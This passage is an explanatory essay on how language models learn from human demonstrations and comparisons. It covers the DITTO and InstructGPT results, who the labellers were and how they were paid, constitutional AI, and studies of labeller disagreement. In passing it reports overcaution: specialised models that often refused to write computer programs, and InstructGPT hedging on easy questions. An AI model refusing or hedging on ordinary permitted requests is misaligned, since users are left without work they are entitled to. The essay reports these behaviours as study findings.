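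One person's results are weak evidence, especially when that person helped design the method. A separate study tested DITTO with 16 people, but not against training on their comparisons. Each participant supplied four emails, often by editing a draft from OpenAI's GPT-4, then judged outputs for new tasks without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8 per cent of its match-ups, compared with 55.5 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning on the same emails and 46.9 per cent for GPT-4 with prompts that the participants wrote themselves. Inexperience is unlikely to fully explain the prompts' lower win rate, because many participants were doctoral students used to writing prompts.

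Email also suits demonstrations unusually well, because anyone who writes emails can show how they write them. The result would not carry over to a medical question that the person cannot answer, and a person's style does not determine how a model should behave towards everyone else. The specialised models lost some general ability, and often refused to write computer programs until the researchers switched off the added training for such requests.

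### Where the gain comes from

Shaikh and colleagues' results also bear on why comparison-trained language models have done so well. DITTO and ordinary fine-tuning used the same demonstrations, so the 13-point difference between them came from how each algorithm used those demonstrations, not from asking people a different question.

The same ambiguity affects the summarisation and InstructGPT results. In both experiments, the comparison-trained models, unlike the demonstration-trained baselines, were also trained on their own outputs. Part of their lead may therefore come from that training, which designers could have provided without collecting human comparisons.

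DITTO performed much better when it collected the model's attempts repeatedly than when it collected them only once, at the start. In a test on emails and blog posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the full method won 70.1 per cent of its match-ups, while the version that collected attempts once won 57.3 per cent.

Imitation can also work better when the examples are better. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), one model imitated summaries that had been refined using written human feedback. Its summaries did about as well as human-written ones, winning 51 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points. A model that imitated the unrefined summaries won 44 per cent. The researchers used only 100 pieces of written feedback, though they also selected the best of several refinements.

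Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, isolated the effect of practice more carefully. They returned to the Reddit summaries and used one fixed set of human comparisons to train models in two ways. The first method trained the policy directly on the comparisons. The second fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, used it to rank 25 summaries that the policy wrote of each post, and trained the policy on the best and the worst. Both methods used the same starting model, training algorithm and number of training steps. The policy that practised on its own summaries had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, without any further human judgements.

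This is puzzling, because the reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two procedures end with the same policy if training always finds the best fit and the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of scores. Direct training treats the log of a reply's probability as its score, so any policy is also a reward model, and training a separate one should not help.

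Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. They illustrate a related point with a maze. A model can recognise a good route if it has learned only that such a route reaches the exit without going through a wall, but to find one it needs to know which way to turn at every junction. A model may need only a limited set of comparisons to learn the simple rule for judging, and reinforcement learning can then find the complicated behaviour that satisfies it.

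If the advantage exists because judging is easier than writing, it should disappear when judging is just as hard. The researchers tested this first by asking for summaries of only two words, which makes writing much simpler, and the gain from practice fell to about one point. They then replaced the standard of quality with a count of how many words matched a hidden human summary, in order, and practice brought no gain. A model could apply that standard only by memorising the hidden summaries, and once it had memorised them it could also write them out.

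Swamy and colleagues also tested rival explanations. Nearly tripling the number of posts the policy practised on barely helped, so extra practice material alone does not seem to be the explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking out the best summaries as one of the same size, which fits the idea that judging is simple. They claim only that they failed to refute their own explanation. All the tests used summaries, and a language model, GPT-4o, did most of the judging.

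If they are right, the benefit comes from learning a standard and then practising against it, and comparisons are only one way to learn the standard. Designers can also fit a reward model to demonstrations, as inverse reinforcement learning does. Swamy and colleagues cite experiments in which this improved on imitation for language models too. They also prove that one simple way of comparing demonstrations with a model's own outputs has, on average, the same effect as plain imitation. DITTO uses a different formula and keeps outputs from earlier stages, so the proof does not contradict its results, but it does show that practice helps only under some training objectives.

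The language experiments changed both what people were asked to do and how the model was trained. The large wins for comparisons are therefore poor evidence that people express their values more accurately by choosing than by demonstrating.

### Who judged the results

In the Atari games, the score showed which agent had done better. Researchers had no such score for language, so they asked people to judge the outputs, often the same people who had labelled the training data. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers to agree with the researchers' judgements. Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on their labelling team to evaluate InstructGPT.

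Having the same team label the data and judge the results especially favours comparison-trained models. A reward model learns to predict which of two replies the team will choose, and the team makes the same kind of choice in the evaluation. Any taste the labellers share, such as a liking for longer answers, therefore helps the model in both training and evaluation. A model trained on the team's demonstrations may pick up how they write, but it hasn't been trained on how they choose between replies.

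Ouyang and colleagues ran a preliminary check with labellers who had produced none of the training data. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did, so the model had not merely learned one team's preferences. But the GPT-3 in that test had learned from neither demonstrations nor comparisons, so the check cannot show which of the two produced the improvement these labellers saw.

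Using a language model as the judge avoids the influence of the labellers' tastes but introduces the model's own biases. Shaikh and colleagues ran their user study partly because GPT-4 tends to favour text that resembles its own. When the goal is to write one person's emails, that person is the right judge, even if she also supplied the training data. But a public chatbot has to serve people outside the labelling team, and a high win rate within the team does not show that those users would choose the same replies.

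## Records of who the labellers were and how they were chosen

Whether labellers' preferences match those of a system's users depends partly on who the labellers are and how they were chosen. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers described both in some detail for InstructGPT. Anthropic's researchers did the same for their own assistant. Outsiders know much less about the people who label data for current models.

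### How OpenAI chose InstructGPT's labellers

Ouyang and colleagues found their contractors through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. They wanted people who could spot harmful text and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. For legal reasons they could not hire by demographic group, so they gave candidates a test.

Candidates labelled which pieces of text were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several outputs for the same prompt. The researchers did both tasks themselves and looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75 per cent of the time on each. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven, looking for an average of 6. In addition, candidates said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers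 treated the thresholds as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively, from anonymised results.

Three of these four measures rewarded candidates for judging as the researchers did. This was fairly hard to do, since in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries the researchers had agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. A test like this removes careless candidates, but it can also remove careful ones with different tastes. If the researchers preferred the warm reply to the panicking speaker, for example, a candidate who consistently favoured brisk advice would have lost marks on the rankings, however closely she read. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many candidates failed or why.

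Whether this is a fault depends on what the designers want from the labellers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that designers who want labellers to extend the designers' judgement to new cases should pick people likely to reproduce it, while those who want to learn a community's views can use a representative sample.

Ouyang and colleagues kept the team of labellers small so that they could communicate more closely with a few people who did the work full time. They trained the labellers and revised the instructions as the project went on. They asked labellers to reward replies that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. When somebody asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. If they are right, some of the hedging came from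 the researchers' instructions, which the model learned through the labellers' rankings.

Nineteen people, just under half the team, answered a voluntary survey about themselves. The percentages in the results are consistent with four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries, including Albania and Zimbabwe. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, 17 had a degree, and none was 65 or older. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can use it to check whether, for example, Filipino labellers ranked replies differently from American ones.

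The labelling team was international, but by an automatic count about 96 per cent of the text it worked on was in English, and the researchers thought the true figure might be 99 per cent or more. Labellers sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in other languages. About four in five of the prompts used for the comparisons came from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, OpenAI took its customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, so people connected to the company were over-represented among the people who wrote the prompts.

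### How far InstructGPT's labels generalised

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had merely learned the habits of particular labellers. They split the labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on the comparisons from four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by labellers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6 per cent of choices by the labellers left out. Guessing would get 50 per cent right, so the models' advantage over guessing was about seven-eighths as large for the labellers left out.

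This is good evidence that the labellers shared standards that a model could learn. But everyone in the five groups had passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and taken their questions to the same researchers. The experiment therefore shows that the model generalised within OpenAI's team, but not that it would generalise to the public.

The separately hired labellers who also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 provide a somewhat broader check. They had not taken the screening test, so screening cannot explain their preference. They also agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened labellers did, which suggests that screening had not made the team unusually uniform. However, they came from the same two suppliers, so they too did this kind of work for a living or on the side. Their choice was also often easy, because GPT-3 was more likely to miss the point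 of the request, and people with very different values can agree that a reply should answer the question.

Neither check provides much evidence about contested values, because few of the prompts raised them. Of the prompts used in the training comparisons, about 1 per cent asked for a moral judgement and about 8 per cent for an opinion. Even if a reward model had mispredicted outsiders' choices on every moral prompt, its overall accuracy would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on questions where people disagree.

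### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a more hands-off approach. Workers talked with Anthropic's assistant and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the assistant into behaving badly and chose the more harmful reply, so that the designers could learn what to train against.

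The researchers largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data from a crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They read samples of the conversations and kept working with people whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied, guessing that these people would also be good at judging replies. They did not filter workers by how often they agreed with anyone.

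When the researchers later compared their own choices with the workers', the two groups agreed only about 63 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues found that screening workers for agreement would have penalised those who often discussed difficult topics. When workers reviewed one another's conversations, these people tended to get lower agreement scores because it was harder to choose between the replies.

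When Anthropic's researchers first looked for their most prolific workers, about 20 people had supplied about 80 per cent of the data. If that share held for the first dataset of 86,000 comparisons, those people made about 3,400 each on average. The researchers then built up a regular group of around 30 "select" workers, half from Upwork and half from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk workers took on more tasks and usually produced 80 to 85 per cent of the group's comparisons each week. Anthropic paid them by the task, which gave them a reason to finish conversations quickly and so affected whose preferences carried most weight.

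The workers had guidance as well as their own intuition. Researchers spoke to the select workers every day on Slack, a workplace chat service, and discussed difficult cases with them. In the written instructions for the helpfulness task, the researchers told workers that the assistant should always be polite and friendly. They also explained that a user in a difficult personal situation might need empathy, while a user with a practical request just wants a concise answer. The user who is panicking about a presentation has both a personal difficulty and a practical problem, so a worker would still have had to decide how much comfort to reward. But the researchers had told her what to look for, much as OpenAI's researchers told their contractors. The two companies differed more in how they selected labellers than in how much they guided them.

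Anthropic surveyed its select workers and a larger group of general workers, who mainly did the harmful-reply task. The table gives the results alongside OpenAI's, as percentages of respondents.

| | InstructGPT team (19 people) | Anthropic's select workers (28) | Anthropic's general workers (115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44 | 46 | 52 |
| Under 35 | 74 | 46 | 25 |
| White | 32 | 68 | 82 |
| University degree | 89 | 71 | 64 |

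OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, but they learned what this meant from quite different people. Most of OpenAI's respondents were young graduates from outside the United States, while most of Anthropic's 115 general workers were white Americans over 35. Only one of the 115 identified as Hispanic, compared with about one in five people in the United States.

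*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) gives more detail on the people who provoked Anthropic's models into bad behaviour. The 324 workers were all in the United States, and a minority of them produced the great majority of the data. The paper also reports 115 survey responses, apparently from the same survey. If so, just over a third of the group answered. The researchers acknowledge that the workers may not be fully representative of the US population. They collected the answers anonymously, so they could not test whether workers' backgrounds affected their work.

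### Pay, time and expertise

Many developers now get their labellers through specialist firms. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) mentions Turing and Mercor as companies that have entered the business. Meta has bought a large stake in Scale AI, which supplied some of InstructGPT's labellers.

The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes conditions at the lower-paid end of the American data-work market. The union and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30 per cent said they were paid for that time. Someone with median pay and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn less than $12 an hour overall.

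Time and training affect the labels more directly. More than half of the workers who get an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87 per cent of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained for. If a false claim takes ten minutes to check and the worker has five, the worker may well prefer a confident reply containing it to a cautious and correct one. Bai and colleagues saw a simple version of this in 2022, when workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work, although the researchers had told them not to reward falsehoods.

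Communications Workers of America campaigns for the data workers it surveyed. Its respondents do many kinds of data work, including rating search results, so its figures do not measure conditions for preference labelling in particular. The union also concludes that American data workers face conditions similar to those other studies have found in poorer countries, but its own survey covered only the United States. InstructGPT's labellers were much more positive. Of the 19 who responded, 17 said their pay was fair and the other two were neutral, although they were answering the researchers who had hired them.

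Developers also pay for professional skill. According to Business Insider's *Inside the unseen operation to turbocharge Claude Code*, about 1,000 software engineers have given feedback to improve Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They worked through Snorkel AI, a firm that hires contractors to teach AI systems specialist subjects. Two of them said they earned $280 per task, but we can't work out their hourly wage without knowing how long a task takes.

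Experts are the obvious choice of labeller when a reply can be right or wrong. Someone who cannot program has little chance of telling which of two long programs will fail, and mistakes become harder to find as models improve. But an engineer's training doesn't help her judge how much comfort a nervous speaker needs. A developer that took all its comparisons from experts would get better judgements of technical replies, but its standards of tact would come from a narrower group. Coyne recommends splitting labelling into separate dimensions and choosing a suitable process for each, which would let engineers judge the code in a reply and other people judge its manner.

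### Written principles in place of labellers

To collect AI feedback, designers typically give a language model a prompt, two replies and a written principle, and ask it which reply fits the principle better. They can then fit a reward model to its answers as they would to a person's. In late 2022, Anthropic introduced a version called constitutional AI, in which a model compared replies for harmlessness while people continued to compare them for helpfulness.

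This moves part of the choice from the labellers to whoever writes the principles, and the more specific the principles are, the more influence their writers have. Suppose a principle says that an assistant should comfort a distressed user before giving advice. A model that follows it will pick the warm reply to the panicking speaker every time, so the data won't show that 20 in 100 labellers would have preferred the brisk one. A vaguer principle, such as "choose the more helpful reply", leaves the decision to the model doing the comparing. Which reply it rates as more helpful depends on its own training, which may well have included comparisons made by an earlier set of labellers.

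Companies now write long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic's is Claude's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants. Anthropic says the later training of Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, aimed for an assistant whose behaviour fits the constitution's values. OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. The companies decide what these documents contain, although members of the public have drafted principles in experiments.

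In 2022, designers were already writing their preferences into the instructions they gave labellers. A human labeller can misread an instruction, forget it or quietly disagree with it, as the workers who rewarded broken web addresses apparently did. A language model may apply the text more consistently, but if it misreads a principle, it may repeat the mistake throughout the dataset. Forty people are less likely to make identical mistakes. They are also more likely to notice when an instruction gives an absurd result in a case its author never considered, and InstructGPT's labellers could raise such problems in a shared chat room.

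Outsiders can read and criticise published principles, which nobody can do with the unspoken tastes of 20 prolific crowdworkers. But a document shows only what its writers intend. Readers cannot tell from it how designers turned each passage into training data, or how often human comparisons trained the model to behave differently.

People still make some of the comparisons. In a notice about how it trains its models, Anthropic says that a model generates several responses to a prompt and human reviewers evaluate them. According to third-party notes on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, on a page titled *Anthropic*, the company uses crowdworkers to select preferred outputs, evaluate safety and attack the model in tests. (A system card is a developer's description of a model and its safety testing.) Anthropic also says the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in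 September 2026, may include data from users' feedback and bug reports. None of these statements gives the relative weight of human comparisons, AI feedback and users' reports.

### What companies disclose

Wan and colleagues scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they make public. Three of the questions concern people who produce new training data. They cover the five largest sources of such data, the instructions the workers received, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections.

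The companies scored about 41 out of 100 on average, and training data was among the subjects on which they disclosed least. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but Wan and colleagues had since changed many of the questions, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Among the six companies that have appeared in every edition since 2023, OpenAI fell from second that year to fifth in 2025, although it had disclosed a lot about InstructGPT's labellers. Meta fell from first to last. The totals also cover matters unrelated to labelling, such as water use, so they are only a rough guide to how open the companies are about their labellers.

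A company could score full marks on the three questions and still leave out much of what the 2022 papers recorded. As Wan and colleagues define them, the questions do not cover how a company selected its workers, how old or educated they were, or whether a few of them supplied most of the data. In the 2024 edition of the index, several companies stated that they used no human labour to create training data.

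Anthropic's statements show how little can count as disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the same index, gives the company the point for disclosing how it acquires data. The evidence is a passage in the system card for its Claude 4 models, which lists data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among several sources. The passage does not give the number of labellers, their countries, the test they had to pass or the instructions they followed.

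ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) quotes a passage from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 about standards for the wellbeing of Anthropic's crowdworkers, which apply wherever the workers live. The passage refers to Anthropic's procurement contracts for the details.

Workers cannot easily supply the missing information themselves. The Communications Workers of America says data workers need to be able to organise without fear of breaking restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Bai and colleagues published their workers' ages and ethnicities in 2022, but in the instructions for the harmful-reply task they told workers that the project was confidential and that they should not share any details.

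## Studies of whether labels express real preferences

Even a full record of who the labellers were would not explain why they disagree. Suppose one labeller picks the warm reply to the panicking speaker and another picks the brisk one. One of them may have misread a reply. Perhaps neither had an opinion, and both chose a reply only because the task required an answer. They may have understood "better" differently, one as kinder and the other as more useful. Or they may have understood the task the same way and disagreed about how much comfort a machine should offer. More careful labellers would reduce misreadings and clearer instructions would reduce misunderstandings, but neither would resolve a disagreement about values.

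*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the material, the task and the people. It also separates systematic from random variation, because a model can learn only from the systematic kind. The sources also interact. For instance, members of different groups may read the same ambiguous text differently, so their disagreement comes from both the text and the people.

### What agreement rates leave open

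The simplest measure of disagreement is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two labellers choose the same output. For InstructGPT, OpenAI reported 72.6 per cent agreement among the labellers who produced the training data and 77.3 per cent among a separately hired group. The first figure is close to the 73 per cent (± 4 points) agreement among researchers in the 2020 summarisation work.

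Anthropic's 2022 figure of about 63 per cent is not comparable, because it measures how often crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers. Bai and colleagues calculated it from 320 comparisons in their test data. They had already removed pairs from their datasets if a worker expressed only the weakest available preference, and including those near-ties would probably have lowered the figure.

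To see what such a rate can mean, suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each labeller independently finds it with probability p. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. If they shared a standard and made mistakes independently, each chose the right answer by that standard with a probability p of about 0.84, and so made a mistake about one time in six.

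But the agreement rate is ambiguous in the same way as the 80 to 20 split in answers about the panicking speaker. If labellers never make mistakes and split 84 to 16 on every pair, two people drawn at random agree about 72.6 per cent of the time. The rate is about the same if labellers all agree on 45 per cent of pairs but have no opinion on the other 55 per cent and choose at random, because two labellers then agree on all of the first group and half of the second.

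Extra labels would help only where people make accidental mistakes. In those cases, a majority vote of three labellers raises the chance of a correct answer from 84 to about 93 per cent.

Agreement also depends on how easy the pairs are, and similar totals can hide many individual disagreements. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's dataset, sorted 400 items twice into categories such as "unhelpful" and "harmful". The totals were nearly the same, with 184 unhelpful items in one pass and 183 in the other. But Cohen's kappa was only 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Given those totals, this implies that roughly three in ten items changed category.

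### What labellers disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) read the disputed replies to find out why labellers disagreed. They used two datasets, both consisting mostly of requests from real users. In MultiPref, four labellers compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five labellers scored both replies in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers inferred preferences from the scores. After the researchers set aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, labellers still disagreed about the better reply in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one labeller who thought it significantly better.

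The researchers then assigned one or more causes of disagreement to each pair in a sample of the disputed pairs. The table shows the most common causes and the percentage of sampled pairs with each.

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| Unclear request | 20 | 22 |
| Errors in a reply | 14 | 24 |
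| Taste in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20 | 0 |
| Safety | 16 | 0 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste and not from labellers' mistakes. Their method cannot fully support this, because they inferred the causes from the replies. For example, when one answer about whether to give a gold or silver necklace is 356 words long and the other is 53, length is a likely cause of disagreement. But nobody asked the labellers whether length determined their choice, or whether they would choose the same way again later. The researchers could also have missed a factual error and attributed the disagreement to style. When three of them coded the same 100 pairs, their agreement was moderate, with kappas just under 0.6.

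Still, the pattern is hard to explain if all disagreement comes from random mistakes. It also suggests that most disputes have little to do with values, since few people have strong convictions about formatting choices such as headings. The disputes that do involve values depend on what users ask. MultiPref includes a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where one reply rejects the idea and the other offers suggestions. Safety caused none of the sampled disputes in HelpSteer2, so a developer that used only that dataset would learn little about how people judge such requests.

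Forced choices can also create disagreement between people who would be content with either reply. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, avoided this by asking 20 Malaysians to judge each reply separately as acceptable or not, and to say why. Three participants judged three replies to each of 107 prompts on topics about which Malaysians might disagree. For 79 per cent of the prompts, two or more replies each won the approval of at least two participants. A method that keeps only the most popular reply would discard the other approved replies.

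Chua and colleagues use the date of Malaysia's independence to illustrate the problem. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Two labellers who choose different dates may know the same history and disagree only about what the question means.

The 79 per cent is weaker evidence of shared support than it looks, because participants accepted 65 per cent of all the replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, any given reply would have won at least two of three votes about 72 per cent of the time. About 80 per cent of prompts would then have had two or more such replies, almost exactly the observed figure. The claim that the discarded replies reflect coherent points of view therefore rests on the participants' written reasons. Participants did, however, accept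 nearly two of the three replies on average, and a forced choice would have recorded only one winner, with no sign that another reply was also acceptable.

### Asking the same person again

Saravanan and colleagues showed in theory that asking a person the same question twice can help distinguish wavering from a settled difference. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, came close to testing this with people. They gave 33 computer science students 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, with two students per item. Each student judged the same items at two different times, once by scoring the replies one by one and once by comparing them. Students could also say they had no preference.

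Two students comparing the same replies gave the same answer 59 per cent of the time. Each student's comparisons matched the preferences implied by that student's own scores 60 per cent of the time. The students were thus about as likely to agree with another student as with their own scores. Many of the mismatches, though, involved a tie rather than opposite preferences. A student's comparisons reversed the preferences implied by their own scores 12 per cent of the time, and two students comparing the same replies preferred opposite ones 19 per cent of the time.

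The study also weakens one of Christiano and colleagues' reasons for using comparisons, which was that people make them more consistently than they give scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that students judging chatbot replies agreed with each other about equally in both formats, with kappas of 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for preferences derived from scores. They deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a student may have had accuracy in mind one time and harmlessness another. Clearer instructions might have made both formats more consistent.

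Few items caused serious disagreement in both formats, and the researchers conclude that ambiguity depends more on the task than on the item. With only two judgements per item, chance explains some of this small overlap, because two people can happen to agree about a difficult item.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were close to random. Many of them seemed to have no opinion. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Psychologists describe a milder version, the *constructed preference*, which a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 per cent death rate.

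Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that designers should check for both before they decide how to combine anyone's answers. They propose four checks: repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the replies, and seeing whether a labeller takes a coherent position across related items. A labeller who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the designers also meant "supportive", would pass all four. To find such labellers, designers would have to interview people about what they think the words mean, or analyse statistically whether different groups interpret the same items differently.

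The researchers tried some of these checks on PRISM, an existing dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled view. One person gave a chatbot's standard greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or as evasive.

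The researchers picked these 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the cases cannot show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of what anybody could have an opinion about. They counted all 18 greetings and pleasantries as non-attitudes, but none of the four exchanges about contested values. Their clearest examples of people without opinions therefore come from exchanges where having no opinion hardly matters, although Ghafouri and colleagues are most worried about value judgements. For value judgements, their evidence suggests that people's views shift with whatever they happen to notice.

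They also looked at PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 71 per cent of people's paired scores were within 15 points of each other, but 17 per cent were more than 30 points apart. One person scored a request to override a reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Three pairs are very few, and one is debatable because it matches a question about the usual degrees of Goldman Sachs executives with a question about where the bank's chief executive studied. Someone who cares about privacy might reasonably score the second higher.

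Both datasets contain scores, while RLHF usually relies on comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete replies can be a more direct task than scoring, and that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. Their findings are a good reason for designers to repeat some questions, but do not show that most comparisons fail to express real preferences.

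### Background and working conditions

Stable preferences may differ between people because of where they live or which group they belong to. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about state privileges for Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous groups. Nationally, 49 per cent supported the privileges and 48 per cent favoured equal treatment. But 73 per cent of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65 per cent of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. If labellers chose between two replies on this subject according to such views, a large majority would prefer one reply if the developer hired only Malays, and the other if it hired only in East Malaysia.

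These are survey answers, not labels, but researchers have also found links between people's backgrounds and their labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which Maarten Sap and colleagues showed that people's beliefs and identities influence what they label as toxic language. The effects may not be as strong in ordinary chatbot comparisons, where people mostly disagree about length and layout. Background should matter most for the small share of prompts that touch on identity, politics or morals.

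A labeller's background seems to affect how consistent her answers are much less than it affects what she prefers. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether ethnicity, sex, age, education, income, politics or religion predicted inconsistency among 97 of the people in PluriHarms, and found that these traits explained little or none of it.

Working conditions could affect labels in ways that surveys of labellers' backgrounds would not detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who spend long periods judging distressing material may come to favour replies that offer immediate comfort. If labellers under this strain supplied 20 per cent of the answers, and the strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting reply, overall support for that reply would rise by 3 points (0.20 × 0.15). Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift,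 because it always goes in the same direction.

Shared conditions also make a large pool less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 labellers work in five teams of 200, and teammates' answers have a modest correlation of 0.1, the pool provides about as much independent evidence as 48 unconnected people.

All these numbers are illustrative, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no data. They propose a hypothesis, five predictions and a pilot study. Even a successful pilot would show only that researchers can reliably measure certain features of a model's replies, such as how soon it offers comfort, not that strain among labellers caused those features. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and it is unclear how often people who compare chatbot replies work under similar conditions. Developers could test the idea directly if they recorded what each labeller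 had seen before each answer.

### Removing inconsistent labels

Some designers remove labels that look unreliable. The original public version of HelpSteer2, for example, omitted pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back for their study. Some labels clearly should be removed, such as the score of 91 out of 100 that one person in PRISM gave to a reply that merely repeated the user's sentence.

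It matters a great deal whether designers remove people who disagree with others or people who contradict themselves. In the population of 100 labellers who never err, where the same 16 people are always in the minority, each member of the majority agrees with 83 of the 99 others, and each member of the minority with only 15. A screening rule based on agreement would remove the whole minority, and the remaining labels would agree perfectly. If instead everybody shared a standard and made mistakes equally often, the rule would not single out any particular group. Screening for agreement therefore does the most damage when labellers really do hold different standards.

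Dsouza and Kovatchev's results show that a rise in agreement can be misleading. When they removed the items on which two students were furthest apart, agreement between the students' comparisons rose from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.64, as it was bound to with the worst disagreements gone. But the match between each student's comparisons and their own scores rose only from 60 to 62 per cent.

Removing people who contradict themselves is easier to defend, because it spares anyone who holds an unpopular view consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent people in PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. But people in PluriHarms never scored the same prompt twice, so the researchers had to use a substitute measure. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

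inconsistency = variance of a person's scores within a theme ÷ variance expected if the same number of that person's scores were picked at random

This can penalise people for making distinctions. For example, two people's randomly picked scores might each have a variance of 1,600. The first person scores five prompts about weapons at 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, which gives a variance of 14 and an inconsistency of about 0.01. The second gives 100 and 90 to two requests for instructions, 50 to a borderline case, and 20 and 10 to two questions about history, which gives a variance of 1,304 and an inconsistency of about 0.8. The filter would rate the first person as more consistent, although the second may have read the prompts more carefully.

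The more consistent half of the group also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Keeping only that half would raise the group's average by about half as much, and a system trained on its labels would probably refuse more requests. That would be an improvement if the permissive scores were careless rather than considered, but this measure can't distinguish the two. Since background barely predicted inconsistency, filtering this way probably wouldn't remove a particular demographic group, but it would remove many people with permissive views.

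The 18.6 per cent is also hard to interpret. The researchers simulated verdicts by repeatedly drawing five people for each prompt. In an appendix, they report that the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Some close verdicts will change whenever the group changes, so unreliable labels may not explain all 17.

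Their analysis also suggests that people are inconsistent mainly about certain subjects. In their statistical model, the variance in inconsistency between themes was more than four times the variance between people. A designer who removes the most inconsistent labels could end up with very little data on the hardest subjects, where a person who wavers may be taking both sides seriously.

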